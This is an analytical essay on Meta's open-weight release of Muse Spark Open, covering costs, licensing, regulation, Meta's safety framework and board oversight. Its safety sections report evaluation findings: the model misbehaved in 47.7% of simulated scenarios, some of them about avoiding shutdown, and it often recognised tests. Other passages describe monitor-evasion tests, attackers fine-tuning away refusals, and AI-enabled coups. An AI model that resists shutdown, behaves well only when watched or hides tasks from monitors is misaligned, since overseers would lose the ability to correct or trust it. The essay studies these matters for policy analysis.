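Ember's selling point is its price. At their highest settings, Ember costs $0.136 per task on the index and Haiku $0.411, for nearly the same score. If Meta published the weights, cloud companies could offer Ember and compete with Meta on price. So the commercial explanation fits Ember best, at least for now. Meta may still open it. Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 after ten weeks, and the same delay for Ember would end in mid-January 2027.

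Wang has also said that users may start on the open model and then scale up, presumably to a closed one such as Muse Wonder. Muse Code can run on either model, so a developer could switch without learning a new tool. Under the simple rule for when release pays, any sales of the closed model that result would offset some of the income Meta forgoes by giving weights away.

If Meta is counting on some users of its open models to later pay for its closed ones, the open models have to be good enough to attract people but weak enough that some upgrade. Meta would then have a reason to keep its open models behind its closed ones even when neither is dangerous. It would also have a reason to keep releasing open models, which is better for developers than the gap in open releases that followed Llama 4.

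### How good the open model is

Meta says that Muse Spark Open is weaker than Muse Wonder, according to AiSeek. People who download Muse Spark Open can train it further, though they probably can't turn it into Muse Wonder this way. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes tools to train it on worked examples or with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

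Developers first train a base model on a very large body of data, then use post-training to teach it particular skills. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 by plotting each model's score on the kinds of tasks targeted in post-training against its score on unfamiliar ones. At a given score on the targeted tasks, Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than expected from the trend for Muse Spark 1.3. Meta attributed this to a larger and stronger base. Outsiders can repeat much of the post-training on Muse Spark Open, but they would have to pay for a new training run to get a larger base.

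Muse Wonder also put Meta roughly level with its closed rivals, though not ahead on everything. Constantin wrote on the day of the launch that the claim came without published benchmarks, and counted it as Meta's third claim of the year to have reached the frontier. Meta's model card does contain results, which Riley reported:

| Test | Muse Wonder Full | Rival | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
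| Intelligence Index, many benchmarks combined | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | Artificial Analysis |
| Legal work, every requirement met | 13.1% | 8.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | From Meta's model card, using Artificial Analysis' version of the test |
| SWE-Marathon, long software projects | 57.5% | 46.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | From Meta's model card |
| ProgramBench, rebuilding a program from scratch | 59% | 70.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) | From Meta's model card |

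The model card warns that the SWE-Marathon figures are not a controlled comparison, and that Meta may not have set up its rivals' models as well as possible. The combined index is the most trustworthy row because Artificial Analysis runs it itself. A two-point gap is small. Whether or not Meta gave its model away, people could no longer count on finding a better one elsewhere.

The published comparisons of Muse Spark Open with other models come from Meta. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reported that it scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agents. Two other American open models, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 31.1 and 27.2.

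Chinese models were stronger at coding. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85 and Muse Spark Open 76.4, with GLM 5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 in between. But Muse Spark Open beat all three on MCP-Atlas, with 89.2. In that test, a model gets a task in plain language and has to work out which of 220 software tools to use and in what order. This is close to a personal agent's main work, so it isn't surprising that Meta's model is good at it.

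After Llama 4, developers have reason to be cautious about a table that Meta compiled. Still, Meta included tests that its model lost, and anyone can download the weights and repeat the tests. Meta's claim to have the most capable American open model was credible in October, but by 3 December Amazon's Ergo had overtaken Meta's model on Raschka's index.

### Who can run 816 billion weights

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promises "the freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home". Its example is a pair of Mac Studios, Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

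The first requirement is memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the model takes up

816 billion × 0.5 bytes = 408 gigabytes

One of these Macs could just about hold that, with some room for the conversation. Unsloth, a company other than Meta, made and shared a compressed copy of this kind, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*. At 8 bits per weight, which preserves more of the original's precision, the model takes up 816 gigabytes and needs both machines.

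Speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read the weights from memory. Like Llama 4, Muse Spark Open uses only some of its weights for each token, 42 billion of them. At 4 bits that is 21 gigabytes per token, and the Mac's memory can deliver 1,200 gigabytes a second, so

maximum speed ≈ 1,200 / 21 ≈ 57 tokens a second

This assumes that two linked machines take turns, each handling its own part of the model. At 8 bits the limit falls to about 29 tokens a second. Apple measured about 25 on two machines and, according to AiSeek, more than 36 on four. Real speeds fall below the limit because the chips also do the calculations, reread the conversation and pass results to each other.

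Twenty-five tokens a second is faster than most people read, so the model would work well for conversation. It is slow for long jobs, since an agent that writes 100,000 tokens while fixing a program would need more than an hour.

MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* predicted that one Mac with enough memory would cost more than $20,000, so a pair would cost more than $40,000. Running continuously at 25 tokens a second, the pair would produce about 788 million tokens a year. The same output from Muse Spark 1.3, a newer model, would cost about $3,350 through the API. The Macs would therefore take about twelve years to pay for themselves, not counting electricity.

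The comparison somewhat understates the value of the Macs, because API customers also pay for input text, and agents usually process far more text than they generate. A machine also produces more in total when it handles several requests at once. Still, most people would buy this hardware to keep their data at home, or to have a model that no company can change or withdraw, rather than to save money.

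Other users have cheaper options or can share the cost. The figures below are for a company that rents eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, at an assumed $2 an hour per chip.

| User | Way to run an open Muse model | Rough cost | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a good gaming PC | Muse Glimmer at 4 bits | Nothing beyond the PC | Their own copy of a small model |
| An enthusiast or a small law firm | Muse Spark Open on two Macs | More than $40,000 | Their own copy, for one or a few users at a time |
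| A company with many staff | Muse Spark Open on eight rented chips | About $140,000 a year | Their own copy, which many people can use at once |
| Anyone else | Muse Spark Open through a hosting company | A fee for each use | A choice of suppliers |

Meta named seven services that offered Muse Spark Open on the first day, including Together AI, Groq and Nebius, a Dutch company in which Meta has invested heavily. Most people who use the model will probably do so through one of these services.

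Meta also presented Muse Spark Open as the first model in its class to run on a pair of these Macs. But MacStories reported that someone had already run GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights, on a single older Mac at up to 17 tokens a second.

### The Muse Model License

Muse Spark Open has stricter terms than Glimmer. The Muse Model License lets developers adapt the model and include it in their own software for free. Any company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue over twelve months exceeds $20 million. Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the licence forbids military use and use in critical infrastructure. Mixpeek, a software company, notes that the Hugging Face download is also gated, meaning users must accept conditions before they get the files.

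A start-up that fine-tunes the model to review contracts and sells the resulting program to law firms owes Meta nothing, however much it earns. A cloud company with revenue of $25 million that sells access to the unmodified model has to negotiate with Meta. With revenue of $15 million, it would not have to negotiate yet, but it would need Meta's agreement as it grew.

This clause is about resale, so it fits its apparent purpose better than Llama's 700-million-user limit did. Unlike that limit, it doesn't single out Meta's social media competitors, which makes the licence more consistent with a wish to spread power. But it applies to far smaller hosting companies than the old limit did.

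Those companies make open weights cheap to use for people without their own hardware. If Meta charges the larger ones a fee, competition can push their prices down only to the cost of running the model plus that fee. Meta also sells Muse models through its own API, so it now competes with these companies while controlling their permission to operate. The clause lets Meta limit how far they undercut its prices.

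A customer that rents access to the model, such as a hospital, might therefore depend on its supplier's relationship with Meta, if the supplier is above the threshold and Meta can end their agreement. Unlike an ordinary API customer, though, the hospital could respond by downloading the weights and running its own copy, which doesn't depend on any hosting company.

### Europe's exemption for open models

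European law gives Meta another reason to open some models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models, but Article 53 exempts free and open models from part of this requirement. Constantin explains that the exemption requires a genuinely open licence and public information about the model's weights, architecture and use.

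The exemption doesn't apply to a model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations in the first stage of training at six for each active weight and each token of training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

With 42 billion active weights, Muse Spark Open would reach the limit if trained on about 40 trillion tokens. Large developers train on amounts in that range, and post-training adds to the total. The model could therefore be above or below the limit, while the larger Muse Wonder is more likely to be above it, whether or not Meta publishes its weights.

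Kitson sees Meta's release of Muse Spark Open as fitting this legal framework, but Glimmer fits it better. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence is plainly open. Muse Spark Open's licence makes some companies ask permission and forbids certain uses, so it probably doesn't meet the Act's standard, even if the model is below the limit for systemic risk. Meta could have used Apache 2.0 for both models, and its choice not to suggests that it valued control over hosting more than the exemption.

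The exemption for open models reduces Meta's paperwork only modestly. Open models still need a public summary of their training content, and Meta had already prepared one, the *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the closed Muse Spark. Meta has refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so it has to show in other ways that it complies, and less paperwork would help. But the exemption is a weak motive for opening a flagship, because it doesn't apply to the most powerful models.

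### American demand for an alternative to Chinese models

The stronger outside incentive comes from the United States. American companies have been adopting Chinese open models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. In a report published on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), from the news site The Record, lists their examples as Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead.

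The report came out five weeks after Muse Spark Open, so it can't have prompted the release, but the demand it describes already existed. Wang told Bloomberg that he expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants it to stay centred in America. According to Kitson, he also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and considers that good. Meta benefits if he is right, as it did when outsiders built tools for Llama.

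This incentive fits both the commercial explanation and the one based on competitive position. It gives Meta a reason to offer the best American open model, which is a much lower standard than releasing its own best model. In October Meta could meet that standard with Muse Spark 1.2 while keeping Muse 1.3 and Muse Wonder closed. Ergo has since raised that standard. If Meta wants the lead back, it will have to open something stronger, so competition from Amazon may help developers more than anything in Zuckerberg's essay.

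Having more than one American supplier of open models also matters because Meta's licence excludes some of the customers the chairs had in mind. An electricity company that took their advice and removed a Chinese model from its control systems could not replace it with Muse Spark Open under the standard terms.

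## Meta's release rules, who decides, and the risk they leave out

Wang gave security as one reason for keeping Meta's best models closed. Meta publishes rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, along with many of its test results, so outsiders can compare his reason with the company's standards.

### How the rules changed

Meta issued its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025 and said it expected to update it. The next version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026 and ends with a log of the changes. Meta released it on 8 April alongside Muse Spark.

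| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard for calling a model dangerous | It would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | It would "substantially contribute" to one |
| Critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower risk | Release | Deploy |
| Dangers covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control over AI |

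More models now count as dangerous, because a model only has to be a material factor in a catastrophe. This addresses an objection in the Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that, under the 2025 wording, a model could help with one important step of an attack and still fall below the threshold.

But Meta also loosened its rules for dangerous models. At the high risk level, the change is smaller than the new label suggests. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpreted the 2025 rules as already allowing release once Meta had reduced the danger. The change is bigger at the critical level, where Meta previously had to "stop" and may now continue if it judges the risks to be "within acceptable levels".

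By the time Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it was citing a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. In the announcement, Meta described the framework's scope only as "the most severe risks".

### Three levels of risk in three domains

Under the April 2026 rules, Meta rates a model's risk first without safeguards and then with them. A model is rated high risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. It is rated critical risk if continued development alone could substantially contribute to one, or if release would uniquely enable a catastrophe that Meta can't prevent. All other models are rated "moderate or lower". Meta may release a high-risk or critical-risk model only if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to moderate or lower.

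| Domain | Catastrophes Meta wants to prevent | Examples of what it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Much cheaper attacks on ordinary company networks, automated discovery of serious software flaws, fraud on a huge scale | Hacking puzzles, then attacks on realistic networks |
| Chemical and biological | Known weapons in the hands of unskilled people, high-impact weapons made by skilled ones, new biological weapons | Laboratory troubleshooting, design of DNA, the steps that usually defeat an attacker |
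| Loss of control | Meta can no longer judge an AI's safety before release, or monitor it in use | Research work done without help, noticing a test, hiding a second task from a monitor |

In cybersecurity, Meta begins with simple puzzles and moves to realistic attacks if a model solves at least 75% of any category within ten tries. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is

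1 − (1 − *p*)^10

This reaches 75% when *p* is only about 13%. A model that succeeds about once in eight attempts therefore gets the harder tests, so the first stage is unlikely to miss a model that is good at hacking. One way to get a high rating at the second stage is to break into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off its standard defenses.

The rules apply only to models that are likely to be more capable in one of the dangerous domains than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, that match a model Meta has already found dangerous, or that were trained with at least 10^26 calculations. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights, so by the usual rule of thumb it would have needed more than 500 trillion tokens of training data to reach that number. It is also weaker than Muse Spark, so the rules probably don't cover it.

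### Why open weights face a harder test

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) states that the same standards apply to open, API and closed releases, but the attacker Meta has to assume differs. When a model is closed, an attacker can try to trick it with prompts, while filters check the inputs and outputs and Meta watches for suspicious accounts. Someone with the weights can run the model without those protections and train it to stop refusing.

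For an open release, Meta therefore has to consider attackers who train the model further. Before publishing the weights, its testers train the model on dangerous subjects to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. Meta applies the same test to APIs that let customers fine-tune a model. Meta could therefore apply its rules consistently and still find the same model safe enough for a closed release but too dangerous for an open one.

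The framework is also stricter than the marginal-risk approach, which takes existing open models into account. Meta asks whether the catastrophe would be possible with existing tools *but without general-purpose AI*. Suppose a Chinese open model can already guide an amateur through making a chemical weapon. A second model with the same ability adds little marginal risk, but it could still be high-risk under Meta's rules.

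### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, almost three weeks after the model's launch. Meta rated Muse Spark without safeguards as high risk in the chemical and biological domain, meaning Meta could not rule out that the model would help someone make or use chemical or biological weapons. The model did substantially better than human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta rated the other two domains moderate or lower.

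Muse Spark solved 65% of the challenges in a standard cybersecurity set on its first attempt, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark scored zero on a harder set of ten attack scenarios. Meta also judged it too weak at long research projects to speed up AI development beyond the company's ability to test it.

The most useful figures for judging an open release come from tests of the steps where attackers usually fail, such as obtaining materials or producing and delivering a weapon. Meta also ran these tests on three open models that it did not name.

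| Score on steps that usually stop an attacker | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did slightly better than Muse Spark on biological threats, equally well on carrying out an attack, and worse on chemical threats. Anyone could already download a model about as dangerous as Muse Spark in two of the three respects. On a marginal-risk view, the case for withholding Muse Spark rests mostly on its 13-point lead on one chemistry test, which is weak evidence. On Meta's stricter view, the availability of model A does not justify releasing Muse Spark.

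Meta AI, the assistant that runs on Muse Spark, refused or safely answered 98% of the requests in a test of dangerous biology. GPT-5.4 scored 75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59%. Meta's rules give 80% as an example of an acceptable score. But Meta tested its own product with its safeguards switched on, so the 98% figure doesn't apply to a copy of the weights on somebody else's computer. In a test of general harmful requests on the model without safeguards, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 4.6.

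In simulated jobs designed to tempt a model into harmful acts, for instance to avoid being shut down, Muse Spark misbehaved 47.7% of the time, just under the 50% that Meta gives as an example of an acceptable maximum. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never misbehaved. Meta published that limit on the day of the launch, when it presumably already had the results, so the pass is not very reassuring. Meta said it ran these tests in anticipation of products in which the model could act more freely.

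Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model it had examined. This matters because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. In Meta's own checks, the model's output mentioned a possible test in about 20% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2% from internal ones. Meta found that this awareness had some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities.

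### Wang's statement, and what changed by October

A month after the launch, in his first interview about the model, Wang told Core Memory that Muse Spark was not suitable for open sourcing (*Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*). The test results support him. Under Meta's rules, a model that is high risk without safeguards can be released openly only if its safeguards still work after an attacker retrains it, and most of the protections Meta described were part of its own product.

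However, Meta had not reported a test of malicious fine-tuning, which would settle the matter. It left this test out because it assumed that users would not have the weights. Under Meta's rules, the planned form of release determines which tests the staff run. Meta had evidently settled on a closed release before it designed the final tests, and Wang had reportedly discussed a closed model as early as July 2025, before Muse Spark existed. Safety is a good reason for the decision, but the danger found in these tests can't have been what first attracted Meta to a closed model.

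Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the same possible chemical and biological danger in a later version that reasons for longer. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) extended the finding to hacking.

| Model | Chemical and biological risk without safeguards | Hacking risk without safeguards | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | High | Moderate or lower | Closed |
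| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | High, or at least not ruled out | High, or at least not ruled out | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement | Open |

Meta nevertheless published the weights of a version built from the even newer Muse Spark 1.2. Meta said that it had given this version "additional safety post-training" because open weights raise their own considerations, and that the model met the thresholds for release. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report.

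Post-training can teach a model to refuse, but under the April rules, Meta assumes that an attacker with the weights can retrain it. If the underlying model was as capable as Muse Spark 1.1, extra refusals should not have been enough. The announcement does not explain what changed. Perhaps Meta found a way to remove the dangerous knowledge or make refusals much harder to undo. Closer testing may also have shown that the model was less dangerous than Meta had feared, since the earlier tests had only failed to rule out a danger. Or the newer framework may set a different standard. The first two possibilities would fit the safety explanation well. The third would mean that Meta changed its rules, perhaps for good reasons, and that the two decisions are not comparable.

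The order of events also gives the safety explanation some support. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model, spent ten weeks on further work and then opened it. A careful developer might do this to see how people misuse a model while it can still withdraw it, but a company that wanted ten weeks of exclusive sales would have done the same.

### What outsiders can check

Meta publishes far more about these tests than it did about its reasons for closing the model. Its April report on Muse Spark is more than 150 pages long and includes many unflattering results. In its rules, Meta commits to publish such a report for each major release, explain why it approved the model, and update the report if it later opens a model it launched as closed.

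Meta doesn't publish the full steps of its catastrophe scenarios, which could help attackers, and it may redact trade secrets. It also did not describe all of Muse Spark's safeguards. These are reasonable precautions, but they mean readers have to trust Meta on how it went from "cannot rule out" to judging the risk acceptable.

Outsiders supply some of the tests. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes a benchmark of 5,874 scenarios that let a model under pressure choose between safe and dangerous tools. Muse Spark chose the dangerous ones less often than other leading models. The researchers also found that models often choose dangerous tools they cannot yet use, so a model may look safe only because it is incompetent. But an outside benchmark is no substitute for letting outsiders decide what to examine, and nobody outside Meta had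 to approve the release.

Researchers can check Muse Spark Open much more thoroughly because, unlike customers of a closed model, they can download it, try to train away its refusals and measure what remains. But if they find that Meta was wrong, Meta will no longer be able to recall the model.

### The risk that is missing

None of the three domains in the April 2026 rules concerns the concentration of power, so the rules have no test or threshold for it. Zuckerberg said in both 2024 and 2026 that this danger worried him more than misuse.

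Meta may think that concentrated power doesn't belong in its release rules, which cover only risks that meet four criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning that Meta can trace a path to it and simulate at least one scenario. It must be catastrophic, meaning devastating on a large scale. It must be net new, meaning impossible at the same scale, cost or level of skill without general-purpose AI. And its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Whether concentrated power meets these criteria depends on the kind.

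| Criterion | A small group uses AI to seize a country | A company slowly becomes dominant through better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Probably passes | The path is clear, but hard to simulate |
| Catastrophic | Passes | Depends on how much control the company gains |
| Net new | Passes if the group needs few human helpers | Probably fails, since companies dominated markets before AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes if nobody can remove the group afterwards | Fails while customers, courts or governments can still respond |

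AI-enabled coups could meet the net-new criterion even though coups are old. A general who wants to seize power today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues worry about a leader who could replace those people with obedient AI systems, which would be new. Meta reasons the same way about fraud, which is also old but which it includes because AI could make it possible at a much greater scale and lower cost.

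The simulation requirement is harder to meet. Testers can't simulate the entire takeover of a country, but they could check whether a model helps an executive plan one, or whether someone has trained it to be secretly loyal to that executive. Meta already accepts this kind of partial evidence for loss of control. It says that many of the catastrophes that could follow are unforeseeable, so it tests for the failure of evaluation and monitoring, which would come earlier. It could likewise test for the failure of the safeguards that stop one person from using a powerful model alone.

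A company's gradual rise to power fits the criteria poorly. Meta says that harms that unfold slowly or that people can partly repair are still serious, and that it handles them through other processes. This is reasonable for most harms but less convincing for power, because once an organisation has gradually become too strong to oppose, the harm is irreversible and it is too late to list it as a risk.

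Section 4.2.4 of the document lists possible catastrophes that Meta can't yet test for because its methods are still immature: nuclear and radiological weapons, AI that controls drones or other machines, and further ways of losing control of AI, such as people gradually becoming unable to supervise it. Concentrated power is missing from this list too. The drone scenario comes closest, since a swarm directed by one person could help in a coup, but Meta includes it because of the deaths, injuries and damage it could cause.

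Meta defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI. That definition doesn't cover a chief executive using a perfectly obedient AI to take over a country, because he would still control it.

Some of the safeguards could make this danger worse. At the critical level, Meta would tighten access to the weights, which makes theft and tampering less likely but also means fewer people would have access to a very powerful model. Meta could keep developing the model if it judged the risks acceptable. Zuckerberg calls laboratories keeping powerful models for themselves the most dangerous scenario, but Meta could do the same under its own rules.

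Meta offers a few partial protections. It promises to assess catastrophic risk from its own use of unreleased models and to give the authorities summaries "as appropriate". Employees can report breaches of the rules anonymously. Meta also plans to publish a description of how its models should behave, including that they should not seek power coercively. These measures could help expose a conspiracy inside the company, but Meta did not design them for that, and the provision on seeking power covers a model pursuing its own aims, not its owner's.

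Meta's framework could address the concentration of power without a new test, since it already includes rules on security, reporting and who may approve what. Meta could limit how long it uses a much stronger model before outsiders get access, or add a rule that no single person can switch off the monitoring of internal use. It could also count the spread of power as a benefit when it weighs a release, because the framework's section on benefits mentions scientific research and productivity but not power. The best defense of the omission is that concentration depends on who holds a model, which no benchmark can measure, so the remedy would be to give everyone access, as Zuckerberg proposes. That is a reason not to add another test, but it doesn't rule out these other changes.

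The October announcement doesn't list the risks in the newer framework, so it gives no sign that Meta has filled the gap.

### Who approves a release

Under the April rules, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk decides whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require better safeguards. Wang, the chief AI officer, also supervises the director, runs the laboratory that builds the models, and receives employees' complaints that Meta has broken its rules. He and the director were the key decision-makers on Muse Spark's risk ratings, after consulting the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams.

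This puts someone with technical knowledge and clear responsibility in charge, but it also means Wang judges a model that his own success depends on. The April text gave Meta's directors only a general duty to oversee products' compliance with the rules.

In his August essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta was giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, and that the board would review whether each release met them. He wrote that nobody, including him, should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He acknowledged that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", but added that the chief executives of all the leading laboratories have extensive authority over releases, and encouraged the other laboratories to copy the arrangement.

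He didn't say whether the directors review a release before or after it happens, or whether they can block it. If they can only review it afterwards, they can't prevent a mistake with open weights.

### How far directors can bind Zuckerberg

A headline that Fortune ran beside Kahn's article on Muse Spark gives Zuckerberg 13% of Meta's shares and 61% of its votes. On those figures, each of his shares carries about ten times as many votes as the average share that anyone else owns:

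(61 / 13) / (39 / 87) ≈ 10.5

Shareholders normally elect directors by voting on each seat separately, though some companies let them pool their votes behind a few candidates, which can give a minority some seats. When each seat is voted on separately, someone with 61% of the votes can choose every director, even if all the other shareholders vote against him. A director who refuses to approve Zuckerberg's criteria therefore depends on him to keep the seat.

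A director usually counts as "independent" if they don't work for the company or have important business with it, even if they depend on the shareholder whose votes elected them. Zuckerberg also announced the new powers as a company policy, and didn't promise that Meta would need other shareholders' agreement to withdraw them. The directors will have to rely largely on test results from Wang's staff unless they hire their own experts.

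The change could still be an effective check. Previously, the executive who built a model could also approve the standard it had to meet. Now people outside his unit have to agree to that standard. If they do so before testing begins, it will be harder for Meta to choose a limit it already knows its model can pass. The timing of the April rules left room for suspicion that Meta had done this.

Directors also owe legal duties to the company as a whole, and they have their own reputations to protect. Zuckerberg could replace a board that opposed him, but he would have to do it publicly, and a director who resigned in protest could explain why. That would alarm employees, regulators and investors at a time when Meta needs their support. Founders with voting control sometimes give way to a board for such reasons. Even if the board only briefly delayed a decision to publish weights, the delay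 would be useful.

So the board is probably most useful against a rushed release, or one that Zuckerberg only mildly favors. It is much weaker if he is determined and willing to accept the consequences.

It offers even less protection against concentrated power. The powers he described concern whether a release is safe. Nothing in the announcement lets the directors make Meta share a model, limit how the company uses it internally, or set a deadline for giving outsiders access. To stop any one person from having sole use of superintelligence, the directors would need authority over the models Meta keeps as well as those it releases.

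Muse Spark Open, a large open release two months after the essay, was an early chance to show the arrangement at work. Meta said in the announcement that the model had met the thresholds in its framework, but did not mention the board.
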